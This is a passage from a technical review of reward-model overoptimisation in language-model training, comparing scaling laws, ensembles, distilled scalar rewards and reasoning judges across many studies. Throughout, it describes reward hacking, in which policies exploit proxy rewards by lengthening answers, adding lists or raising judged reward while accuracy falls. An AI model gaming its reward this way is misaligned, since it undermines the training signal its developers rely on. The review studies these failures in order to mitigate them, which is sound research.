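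More labels also help, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training repeatedly on the same labels did not make up for having few of them. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced the loss to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. For distillation, this suggests spending on more teacher calls before longer student training.

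The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score. It stopped the policy at a certain distance from its starting point, much as ending the run early would have done, though this result may depend on the experimental settings.

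Gao and colleagues also worked out what happens if a developer retrains the proxy during the run, as RoboAlign-R1 does. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. In the reinforcement-learning example above, four rounds would add 1.5 to a gain of 1.1, which is suspiciously large. They expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short. Retraining reduces only the extrapolation error, since new labels from the same teacher don't remove the loss they attribute to noise.

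### A 70B teacher and up to 300,000 labels

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

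Aouad and colleagues use Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as their gold model. The proxies are Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the gold model is between 17 and 117 times larger. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses (300 pairs) to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs.

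They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting. Tilting weights each response by an exponential function of its proxy score, which approximates the exact solution that reinforcement learning aims for. For each number of labels, they recorded the highest gold gain at any strength of optimisation. This is the most a developer could gain from the proxy by stopping at exactly the right point.

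They then fitted the peaks with a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$. The table gives the share of variance that the fit explains ($R^2$). Noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the response that the gold model scores lower sometimes wins. This noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

| Proxy | Labels | Best-of-n | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
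| 0.6B | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The fits are close, but a two-parameter curve through ten points can easily have a high $R^2$, so comparing the fits with those of other curves is more informative. For the 0.6B proxy with exact labels and best-of-n sampling, growth in proportion to $M$ gives an $R^2$ of 0.571 and growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ gives 0.803, so the gain clearly grows much more slowly than either. Plain $\log M$ fits almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ (0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the larger proxies with exact labels, the square root fits better by a statistically significant margin. The experiments therefore firmly establish logarithmic growth, but the case for the square root rests more on theory.

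If the pure law holds and $K$ is large enough not to be the limit, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 100{,}000}{\log 1{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{11.5}{6.9}} \approx 1.29$$

Increasing the number of teacher labels from 1,000 to 100,000 therefore raises the gain by about 29%. Another hundredfold increase, to 10 million, would raise it by 18%, and doubling from 100,000 would raise it by 3%.

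### Why labels run out so slowly

The theory treats fine-tuning as a selection problem. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant, and the policy picks one of them. A policy with no information about the rewards gets the average reward. The gain over that average has two upper bounds.

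The first comes from $K$. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when one distribution moves a KL divergence of $K$ away from another. For normally distributed rewards it gives, for any positive number $t$,

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$$

As $t$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. The limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, where the gain is at most $s\sqrt{2K}$. A policy with a KL divergence of 2 can therefore gain at most two standard deviations.

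The second ceiling comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The policy knows nothing about the reward of any other response, so its expected reward is average and choosing it gains nothing in expectation. At best, the policy can use the labels to find the highest-reward response among the roughly $2pM$ relevant ones they cover. The highest of $N$ normal draws lies about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and the exact bound is $s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Extra labels help only by adding candidates, and the highest reward rises very slowly as the number of candidates grows.

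To show that a policy can come close to these ceilings, Aouad and colleagues use all the comparisons on a few responses. With 1,000 comparisons, they can rank 44 responses completely by comparing every pair. If all 44 are relevant, the best is 2.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with a ceiling of 3.9. As the number of comparisons grows, the achievable gain comes within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the ceiling. The same law holds for noisy labels, although it takes more of them to average out the noise.

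### When to stop optimising

The law implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. A smaller budget leaves some of what the student has learned unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many labels, the upper bound justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and the construction that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable justifies half that.

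The law is much less useful for setting the budget itself. If all responses are relevant, 1,000 labels support a KL divergence between 3.8 and 7.6, which corresponds to an n between 120 and 5,400 in best-of-n sampling. These figures also don't apply to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a budget that suits one method would stop the other at the wrong point.

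A developer with a real teacher can find the peak more directly. The teacher could score 500 of the policy's responses at each of 20 checkpoints, and the developer could stop training when the average score stops rising. With 500 scores, the average is accurate to about 0.04 standard deviations. This takes 10,000 teacher calls, which is few compared with the 1.6 million scores in the example at the start of this report. The same check would be more expensive with human raters.

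Several of the theory's assumptions fit language models badly:

- The rewards are not quite normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four test prompts, and all four distributions leaned the same way, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. Very good responses are then rarer than the theory assumes.
- In the theory, a response without a label is a complete unknown. Every test prompt in the experiments was new, so taken literally the theory predicts no gain at all. The proxies succeeded because a language model carries what it learned over to similar text, and the fraction $p$ is a rough stand-in for this ability. If $p$ is 1%, the upper bound rises by 58% between 1,000 and 100,000 labels instead of by roughly 29%.
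- More labels also meant more prompts. The smallest proxy dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve may partly reflect variety of prompts, and 100,000 labels on ten prompts would probably be worth less than the law predicts.
- Nobody trained a policy. Tilting reweights responses from the starting policy, so it can't produce the strange new text that reinforcement learning sometimes finds.

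The last point matters most for distillation, because extrapolation error makes the gold score fall. The law also describes only the height of the peak, but a developer who optimises past it needs to know how steeply the score then falls.

### Estimating the loss before training

Another way to find out how much a student costs is to calculate it from samples. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. Suppose a policy trains perfectly against a student $r_S$ with KL penalty $\beta$. Its gain in the teacher's score $r_T$ is then

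$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r_T,\; \frac{e^{r_S/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_S/\beta}\big]}\right)$$

The covariance is over responses from the reference policy, so a developer can estimate it without training anything, by scoring the same sample of responses with both the teacher and the student. Using the student's scores in the exponential gives the gain from training on the student, and using the teacher's gives the gain from training on the teacher. In the four-response example, the formula gives the same drop in mean teacher score as solving for the policy did.

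If the teacher's and student's scores for responses to a prompt are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the policy trained on the student gets $\rho$ times the gain of the policy trained on the teacher at the same KL divergence. With a correlation of 0.88, it loses 12% of the gain however far the optimisation goes. Under this assumption, the gold score never falls as optimisation continues, so a fall is a sign of errors that aren't normally distributed, such as a student badly overrating a few rare responses.

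In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on summarisation and safety, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. They needed more when $\beta$ was small, because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the average. A faulty student also does the most harm when $\beta$ is small, and a sample that misses the rare overrated responses will make it look safe. The experiments used a single reward model in both roles, so they don't test how well the formula predicts the loss from a student.

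The estimate also assumes perfect optimisation. Best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical limit in both tasks, but PPO and GRPO fell well short of it, even after an extensive search for good settings. The estimate is therefore a better guide to the results of best-of-n sampling than to those of a GRPO run.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to binary labels, and they suggest training on how strongly one response is preferred, as RM-Distiller does with its score gaps. None of the gold-model experiments described here tests whether this moves the peak.

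### Several students instead of one

A developer can also train several students and combine their scores, on the theory that a bad response is unlikely to score well with all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, so that disagreement lowers the reward.

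Suppose the five proxies all give a good response 3. For a bad response, four of them give 2 and the fifth mistakenly gives 8. The bad response has the higher mean, 3.2 to 3, but the good response ranks higher by lowest score, 3 to 2, and by the mean minus a variance penalty with a weight of 0.5, 3 to 0.3.

Coste and colleagues ran their experiments both with exact labels and with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human raters. With 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,500 responses to pick from, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single proxy by up to about 30% with exact labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the proxies' scores did when labels were flipped.

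The smaller figure is more relevant to distillation from a scalar teacher, which always gives the same response the same score. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to observe with exact labels at the sizes they could use. A reasoning judge is closer to the noisy case because its verdict can vary between attempts.

With PPO, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the final score. The results held for larger proxies and with more training data, and four or five ensemble members gave most of the benefit. Validation loss did not predict which proxies were safe to optimise against. Among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, the one with the highest loss was not overoptimised, while some with lower losses were. Gao and colleagues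 had found weak evidence that validation loss does predict robustness, but across proxies with very different sizes and amounts of data.

Using an ensemble reduces the savings from distillation. Five 44-million-parameter proxies have 220 million parameters in total, still about 30 times fewer than the gold model. Five 1.3-billion-parameter proxies have 6.5 billion, almost as many as the gold model, so a developer with a scalar teacher of that size might as well use the teacher.

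### One encoder, several heads

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, cut this cost by sharing almost everything. A single language model encodes the prompt and response, several small linear layers (heads) each turn the encoding into a score, and the lowest score is the reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \min_i\, H_i\big(F(x,y)\big)$$

Here $F$ is the shared encoder and $H_i$ is the $i$-th head. Scoring a response takes one pass through the encoder, regardless of the number of heads. Any disagreement between the heads comes from their different random starting values.

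Ahmed and colleagues used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, and trained a policy with PPO for 15 epochs to provoke overoptimisation. The policy's gold score rose and then fell when it was trained against an ordinary proxy. A proxy with three heads on a shared encoder largely prevented the fall, and gave a gold score similar to that of an ensemble of three separate proxies. Each separate proxy trained for three epochs and the shared model for one, so the shared model took about a ninth of the compute to train. About three heads seemed to work best in their tests, and more may add noise instead of useful variety.

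The results average three runs on one dataset. The members of the comparison ensemble all started from the same pretrained model, so they are not very different from one another, and matching the ensemble is a weaker result than it appears.

### Errors that every student shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much that common starting point matters. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. All 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they ranked a different one highest more than half the time.

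Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those with shared pretraining. On summarisation, with the largest proxies of 3 billion parameters, a larger reward model preferred the mixed-pretraining ensemble's picks to the starting policy's responses in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score often fell late in training for single reward models and sometimes for shared-pretraining ensembles, but rarely for mixed ones. Heads on a shared encoder are even less diverse than models with shared pretraining, because they also share nearly all of the fine-tuning.

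Even the mixed ensembles failed when all the members made the same mistake. Policies trained for helpfulness began to write lists in about half their answers, although lists appeared in only 8% of the human-preference data, equally often in preferred and rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length. All five members rewarded these habits, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

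Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging $n$ reward models brings the trained policy's gold score towards that of a policy trained on the gold model. The gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the models' errors average out to zero. An error that all the models share doesn't average out. If half of each student's error variance is common to all of them, averaging five students cuts the error variance by 40%, and adding more students can't cut it by more than 50%. Students that learn from one teacher's labels, on the same pairs and with the same starting model, probably share much of their error.

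Combining judges built from different starting models does not always prevent overoptimisation either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned school mathematics from the average verdict of four different language models, one of which was the learner itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but with long training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The experiment did not test using the lowest score as the reward, which Coste and colleagues had found safer than averaging when labels were noisy.

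Some later designs are meant to provide variety with less compute than separate models need. One uses LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a shared model throughout, not only at its output. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles of these adapters resisted reward hacking better than linear heads did. Another option is to average the weights of several reward models, which leaves only one model to run.

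A single, better-regularised student may do as well as an ensemble. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compress each response into a short, noisy code before scoring it, and penalise the reward model for keeping information that doesn't help to predict preferences. They compared Llama-2-7B policies trained with PPO on helpfulness prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. The policy trained against this reward model won 58.5% of comparisons with the policy trained against a standard one and lost 13.9%. Against a policy trained on an ensemble's mean score, it won 49.2% and lost 15.3%. The lead over the ensemble was smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, with 34.8% wins and 22.0% losses.

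The code could also help detect when the policy is exploiting the reward model. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting it lay far from the starting policy's responses in the space of codes, a pattern that did not appear in a standard reward model's internal representations. Measuring this distance takes no teacher calls, so a developer could use it to decide when the policy has moved far enough to need the teacher's scores again.

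## Training against the original judge or a smaller scorer: head-to-head results

RM-Distiller, Z-Reward and RoboAlign-R1 all lack a control policy trained on the teacher's own scores. Other groups have run that control or something close to it.

### A judge against its own copy

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made the comparison early. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model takes the place of human annotators. Their judge was PaLM 2 XS, an "extra-small" Google language model, and their policy was a version of the same model fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the policy with two rewards from this judge:

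- For the distilled reward, the judge compared pairs of summaries. It read each pair in both orders, and its averaged probabilities became a soft label. A reward model, also built on PaLM 2 XS, learned from these labels and scored the policy's summaries.
- For the direct reward, the judge rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the mean of its probabilities over the ten scores, as in Z-Reward, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

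Human annotators then ranked the summaries. The table also includes a third policy, trained on a reward model distilled from the much larger PaLM 2 L.

| Judge | Reward | Preferred to the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | direct | 74% |
| PaLM 2 XS | distilled | 68% |
| PaLM 2 L | distilled | 71% |

In a direct comparison, annotators preferred the policy trained against the original judge to the one trained against the distilled reward 60% of the time. The judge-trained policy beat the starting policy 74% of the time and the distilled-reward policy beat it 68% of the time, which are leads of 1.05 and 0.75 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The distilled reward therefore kept about 72% of the improvement. These leads predict that the judge-trained policy would beat the distilled-reward policy 57% of the time, close to the observed 60%.

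Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss. The reward model may copy the judge imperfectly, and it may become less accurate as the policy changes, because it was trained on the starting policy's summaries. A third possibility is that the judge is worse at comparing pairs, its task in the distilled version, than at its task in direct training. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

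This copy saved little or no compute, since the judge and the reward model were the same size. Distillation's practical advantage is that the developer can use a bigger judge. PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs, 15 points more than PaLM 2 XS. But the policy trained on its copy beat the starting policy only 3 points more often than the policy trained on the small judge's copy, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Lee and colleagues didn't directly compare training on the large judge's copy with training on the small judge's own scores. The win rates above imply a slight lead for the small judge, 54% to 46%.

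This result is old for the field and comes from a single small judge. Using a language model's judgement directly as the reward has since become common. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training in which a judge grades responses against a written rubric in domains without checkable answers. Later experiments have mostly compared a scalar reward model with a judge that reasons in writing. The judge does better in the experiments below, but the margin depends heavily on how its verdicts are converted into rewards. The judge did worse in the image-editing comparison in the section on Z-Reward, but that judge, GPT-4.1, had not been trained on the task.

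### A small gain in product search

*SHE* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to grade how well a product on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, matches a customer's search. The policy interprets the search, interprets the product, checks the category, checks the attributes and gives a grade. The last three steps have known answers. For each of the first two, a 13-billion-parameter generative reward model explains whether the step is correct, then gives a yes-or-no verdict.

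In an appendix, they compare this judge with a scalar reward model on macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each grade and averages over the grades. GRPO scored 77.04 without a reward model, 77.31 with the scalar model and 77.66 with the generative judge. The scalar model therefore produced 44% of the judge's gain.

Both gains are small. With 13,000 test items, the standard error on an accuracy of 77% is nearly 0.4 points, about the size of the difference between the two reward models. The reward's design may also have limited the difference. In the main experiments, a correct grade earns 1.0 and each correct earlier step earns 0.2, so the two steps that the reward model judges supply at most 0.4 of a possible 1.8. Jiao and colleagues don't say whether the scalar model learned from the generative one's verdicts, so the comparison shows the loss from using a scalar reward but not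 from distillation.

Another reason they give for preferring the judge is that its explanation shows why it marked a step wrong, whereas a developer who sees a strange scalar score has nothing to inspect.

### The same recipe with reward models from 7B to 72B

A distilled student is usually smaller than its teacher, and a smaller reward model might train a worse policy regardless of the labels it learned from. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) helps to isolate the effect of size. The team trained scalar reward models from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using the same 82,000 preference pairs, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning policy against each with the same GRPO recipe.

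The policies trained against the four reward models differed more than the models' RewardBench scores of 92.0%, 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2% would suggest. The team tested the policies on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, with and without style control, an adjustment that separates the substance of an answer from features such as length. The policy trained against the 72B model did best under style control. The one trained against the 7B model did much worse with style control than without it, so part of its apparent improvement was style. This fits the training curves, in which answers grew longer as the 7B model's reward rose but stayed much more stable in length with the 72B model.

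The effect also appeared outside chat. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the policy trained against the 72B model was about 3 points more accurate than the one trained against the 7B model, even though the recipe excludes mathematics problems from this stage's training prompts. On programming benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1 point.

RewardBench gives poor guidance, according to the team, because scores above 90% are close to saturation, so further gains matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model. This fits the plateau that Malik and colleagues found with PPO.

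The recipe may have put the small models at a disadvantage. It had no KL penalty because the 72B model's rewards were steady enough without one, but the team reports that smaller reward models need a KL penalty and rescaled rewards to keep training stable. With both, a 7B model might have come closer.

None of the small models was distilled from the 72B model. All four learned from the same pairs, whereas a student could also learn from the 72B model's score differences on as many of the policy's own answers as the developer chose to label. That might close some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because small proxies in the gold-model experiments also learned from a larger model's labels and still overoptimised sooner than large ones.

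Suppose a policy with 7 billion parameters writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and the reward model reads only the answer, as in Nemotron-Cascade. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of the arithmetic: 31.5 trillion for writing the response and 36 trillion for scoring it with a 72B model. A 7B scalar model needs only 3.5 trillion for scoring. Although it is about ten times smaller, switching to it cuts the total by only about half, and by less once the policy's own updates are included. Scoring also takes a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic, because reading an answer is faster than writing one. The 72B model does need far more memory, which may matter more to a small team than the arithmetic.

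Even training against the 72B reward model lowered an 8B policy's score by 21 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as word limits. The team attributes the drop partly to a conflict between what people tend to prefer and what the instructions strictly require. A later training stage with automatically checked instructions raised the score above its original level.

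Developers can also limit how long the policy trains against a reward it might exploit. For this reason, Amazon's training recipe *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the preference reward in the last of its eight stages, after rewards that are harder to exploit. Nemotron-Cascade uses the preference reward first because it makes the model less repetitive and helps the later stages on mathematics and code.

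### Very small reward models

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) uses much smaller models, with 150 and 400 million parameters. They are built on ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions and predicts missing words. The prompt shows two answers and ends with a sentence that has a blank for the better one, which the model fills in.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
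|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 400M specialists, one per domain | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One 400M model for all domains | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| SteerLM reward model, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

On RewardBench, the specialists match a model 175 times larger on reasoning but trail it by 11 points on chat. The comparison favors the specialists, as Pan acknowledges, because they receive both answers at once, while the standard RewardBench test scores each answer separately. The overall figure also assumes that each prompt goes to the right specialist.

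The paper's main text reports no policy trained against these models, so the specialists' usefulness as a training reward is unknown. The 7B model in Nemotron-Cascade is a reason for caution, since it scored 92.0% and still encouraged longer answers. Pan was concerned instead with systems that score candidate answers for every user query, arguing that a large reward model is a recurring expense there but a one-time expense in training.

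Small pairwise models would save a lot of computation if the results held up. Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 comparisons of two responses each. With a 400M model, this needs about a twenty-fifth of the computation of scoring the eight responses once with a 70B model. The 28 verdicts must still be turned into eight rewards, and judges that reason raise the same problem.

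### Why a reasoning judge makes an awkward reward

GRPO needs one number per response, with differences that reflect quality. Several properties of reasoning judges get in the way.

A judge's written scores are coarse and often tie, so Z-Reward and RLAIF average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. But when the judge writes out its reasoning first, it often assigns nearly all the probability to one score, so the average is hardly finer than the written score.

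Many judges compare two responses instead of scoring one. A common workaround is to compare each response with a reference answer and use the probability that the judge prefers the response as its reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that these probabilities also collapse towards 0 or 1 after the judge reasons. Suppose four responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. After GRPO's normalisation, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the policy gets no information about which of the two good responses is better.

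The last difficulty is that judges are slow when they reason before giving a verdict. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, timed an 8-billion-parameter judge on pairs of responses. It took 27 seconds to give a verdict when it reasoned first, compared with 0.12 seconds when it answered immediately.

### Rewards from rankings

*RRC*, short for ranking-based reward construction, uses the judge only to choose between responses and builds the reward from the number of wins. It does this in two ways. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares the policy's responses to a prompt with each other, and each response earns 0.1 points per win. Four strictly ranked responses get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which GRPO normalises to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In anchor-guided ranking, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of answers that a reference policy wrote beforehand.

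Judges make mistakes, so the method can repeat each comparison several times and take the majority verdict. Verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then searches for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a generative one on the same 40,500 human preferences, starting from the same Llama model. They then trained an 8B Llama policy with GRPO against each. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the version of the policy that reasons before it answers. The last column is calculated for a group of eight responses, with eight anchors and every pair compared.

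| Reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model | Judgements per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0 |
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 | 8 |
| Judge, probability of its verdict | 31.4 | 35.8 | 8 |
| Judge, wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 | 28 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 64 |
| Judge, wins within the group, 8 votes | 37.8 | 40.0 | 224 |
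| Judge, wins against anchors, 8 votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 512 |

The judge's advantage over the scalar model is only 0.9 points at 3B and 2.6 at 8B when the reward is the verdict's probability, but about 5 to 8 points with rankings. At 8B, the scalar model produces 42% of the improvement that anchors with eight votes produce. On a test of general knowledge, the scalar reward lowered the policy's accuracy from 55.4% to 52.7%, while the best ranking reward raised it to 57.3%. The pattern was similar for a Qwen policy, which scored 27.8 with the 3B scalar model, 30.9 with the verdict's probability and up to 35.8 with rankings.

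Only the generative judge trained on the annotators' written reasons, which are part of the preference data. Some of its lead over the scalar model may come from that extra information rather than from its ability to reason. As in *SHE*, the scalar model was not distilled from the judge. Fitting a scalar model to the judge's majority verdicts would show how much of the 8-point lead distillation preserves. That model would need eight quick passes per prompt instead of hundreds of written judgements.

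Wins within the group only partly reflect how much better one response is than another, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that win counts do reflect this. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.5. If the judge ranks them correctly, they get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the same as four evenly spaced responses. Against eight anchors of quality 1 to 8, they get 8, 8, 8 and 2 wins, which shows the large gap but not the small ones. Anchors also stop being informative once the policy beats all of them, which is a risk in long runs because the anchors never improve. Wang, Zhu and colleagues kept them fixed because anchors drawn from the current policy would make the reward for the same answer drift as the policy improved.

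The claim that anchors are the cheaper option holds only for large groups. With eight anchors, they require fewer judgements than comparing every pair once a group has more than 17 responses. A group of 32 needs 256 judgements instead of 496, but a group of eight needs 64 instead of 28.

### Reasoning only when the quick verdict is uncertain

Fast-Slow Thinking RM combines a quick judge and a reasoning judge in one model. The model reads a prompt and two responses, and its first output token, A or B, is the quick verdict. If that verdict looks unreliable, the system appends the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the model reason before it decides. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so the model doesn't have to process it again.

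Two measures decide when to reason:

$$C^I = \big|P(A) - P(B)\big|, \qquad C^T = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{x\in \text{top 20 others}} -\log P(x)$$

$C^I$ is low when the model has no clear preference between the two responses. $C^T$ is low when the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B take up a noticeable share of the probability, which suggests that the model is unsure what to output. The model reasons only if both measures fall below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average over the training pairs where the quick verdict was correct.

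The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 77.6% accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult factual comparisons, when it always gave a quick verdict without reasoning. It averaged 84.2% when it reasoned every time, and 84.3% with 22.5% fewer tokens when it reasoned on only some pairs. In that mixed mode, it skipped reasoning on 39% of the 14,632 test pairs, and its quick verdict was right on 96% of those.

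Reasoning does not always improve the verdict. On JudgeBench, the quick verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong for 18% of pairs, and the reverse held for 26%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for the actual mixture, so improving that choice could help more than longer reasoning.

The mixture is still slow as a training reward. It averages 19 seconds per pair on one GPU that handles one pair at a time, so comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight responses would take about 9 minutes. Quick verdicts alone would take about 3 seconds, and batching would shorten both times. The model used 39% fewer tokens on RewardBench but only 6% fewer on JudgeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks. The saving in reinforcement learning would probably be smaller than on RewardBench, because responses from a single policy tend to be close in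 quality. The paper's main text reports no policy trained against the model. Such training would need a method such as *RRC* to turn the model's pairwise verdicts into rewards, because it outputs nothing else.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues compare their model with a related design, in which pairs that an 8B reward model scores with high uncertainty go to a separate large judge, DeepSeek-R1. A developer with a distilled student could send uncertain pairs to its teacher in the same way, and could also use the teacher's verdicts as new training labels, as in RoboAlign-R1.

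### Reasoning trained to support a score

LatentRM, from *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026), keeps the written reasoning but replaces the written score. It uses two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first, the generator, reads a prompt with all its candidate responses and writes an assessment. The second, the scorer, reads the same text plus the assessment and outputs one real number per response. The design resembles DeScore, the video judge described earlier, but LatentRM's generator trains on a different signal.

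The usual approach rewards the generator when the scores it writes put the responses in the right order. LatentRM rewards it when its assessment helps the scorer. The objective for both copies is

$$\max_{\theta,\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and its responses, $z$ is the assessment, $y$ is the correct ranking, $p_\theta$ is the generator, and $p_\varphi$ is the probability of that ranking computed from the scorer's scores. For two responses, $p_\varphi$ is the Bradley–Terry probability.

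Suppose the generator writes two assessments of the same pair. Given the first, the scorer rates the better response 3 points higher, and the log-probability of the correct ranking is −0.05. Given the second, it scores the responses equally, and the log-probability is −0.69. Each assessment's training signal is its log-probability minus the average of −0.37, so the helpful one gets +0.32 and the unhelpful one −0.32. If both assessments had ended with written scores in the right order, the usual reward would have been the same for both.

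Lee, Bai and colleagues compared LatentRM with three alternatives built on the same Qwen model and the same data. The alternatives were an ordinary scalar model, a generative model that writes its scores, and a "separate goals" model, which has LatentRM's two parts but trains the generator on the order of its written scores. The researchers then trained a 4B policy against each reward model for 100 GRPO steps. Another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, compared the policies' answers, with a correction for length.

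| Reward model | Rank correlation on held-out data | RM-Bench accuracy | LatentRM's policy preferred to this one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 58.5% |
| Generative | 0.588 | 81.3% | 51.5% |
| Separate goals | 0.706 | 81.7% | 52.0% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | – |

LatentRM's policy also beat the starting policy, 56.9% to 43.1%. It won more often against the scalar model's policy (58.5%), so training against the scalar model seems to have made the policy slightly worse than it was at the start. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the win rates imply that the generative model's policy would beat the scalar model's about 57% of the time, similar to the 60% that Lee, Phatale and colleagues measured for the direct judge in 2023.

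The generative model trained a better policy than the scalar model, even though it was much less accurate on held-out data (0.588 against 0.673). That data came from the same sources as the training set, where a scalar model can do well by using surface patterns. RM-Bench ranked the two reward models in the same order as their policies, perhaps because the responses it compares come from a single model, as they do in reinforcement learning.

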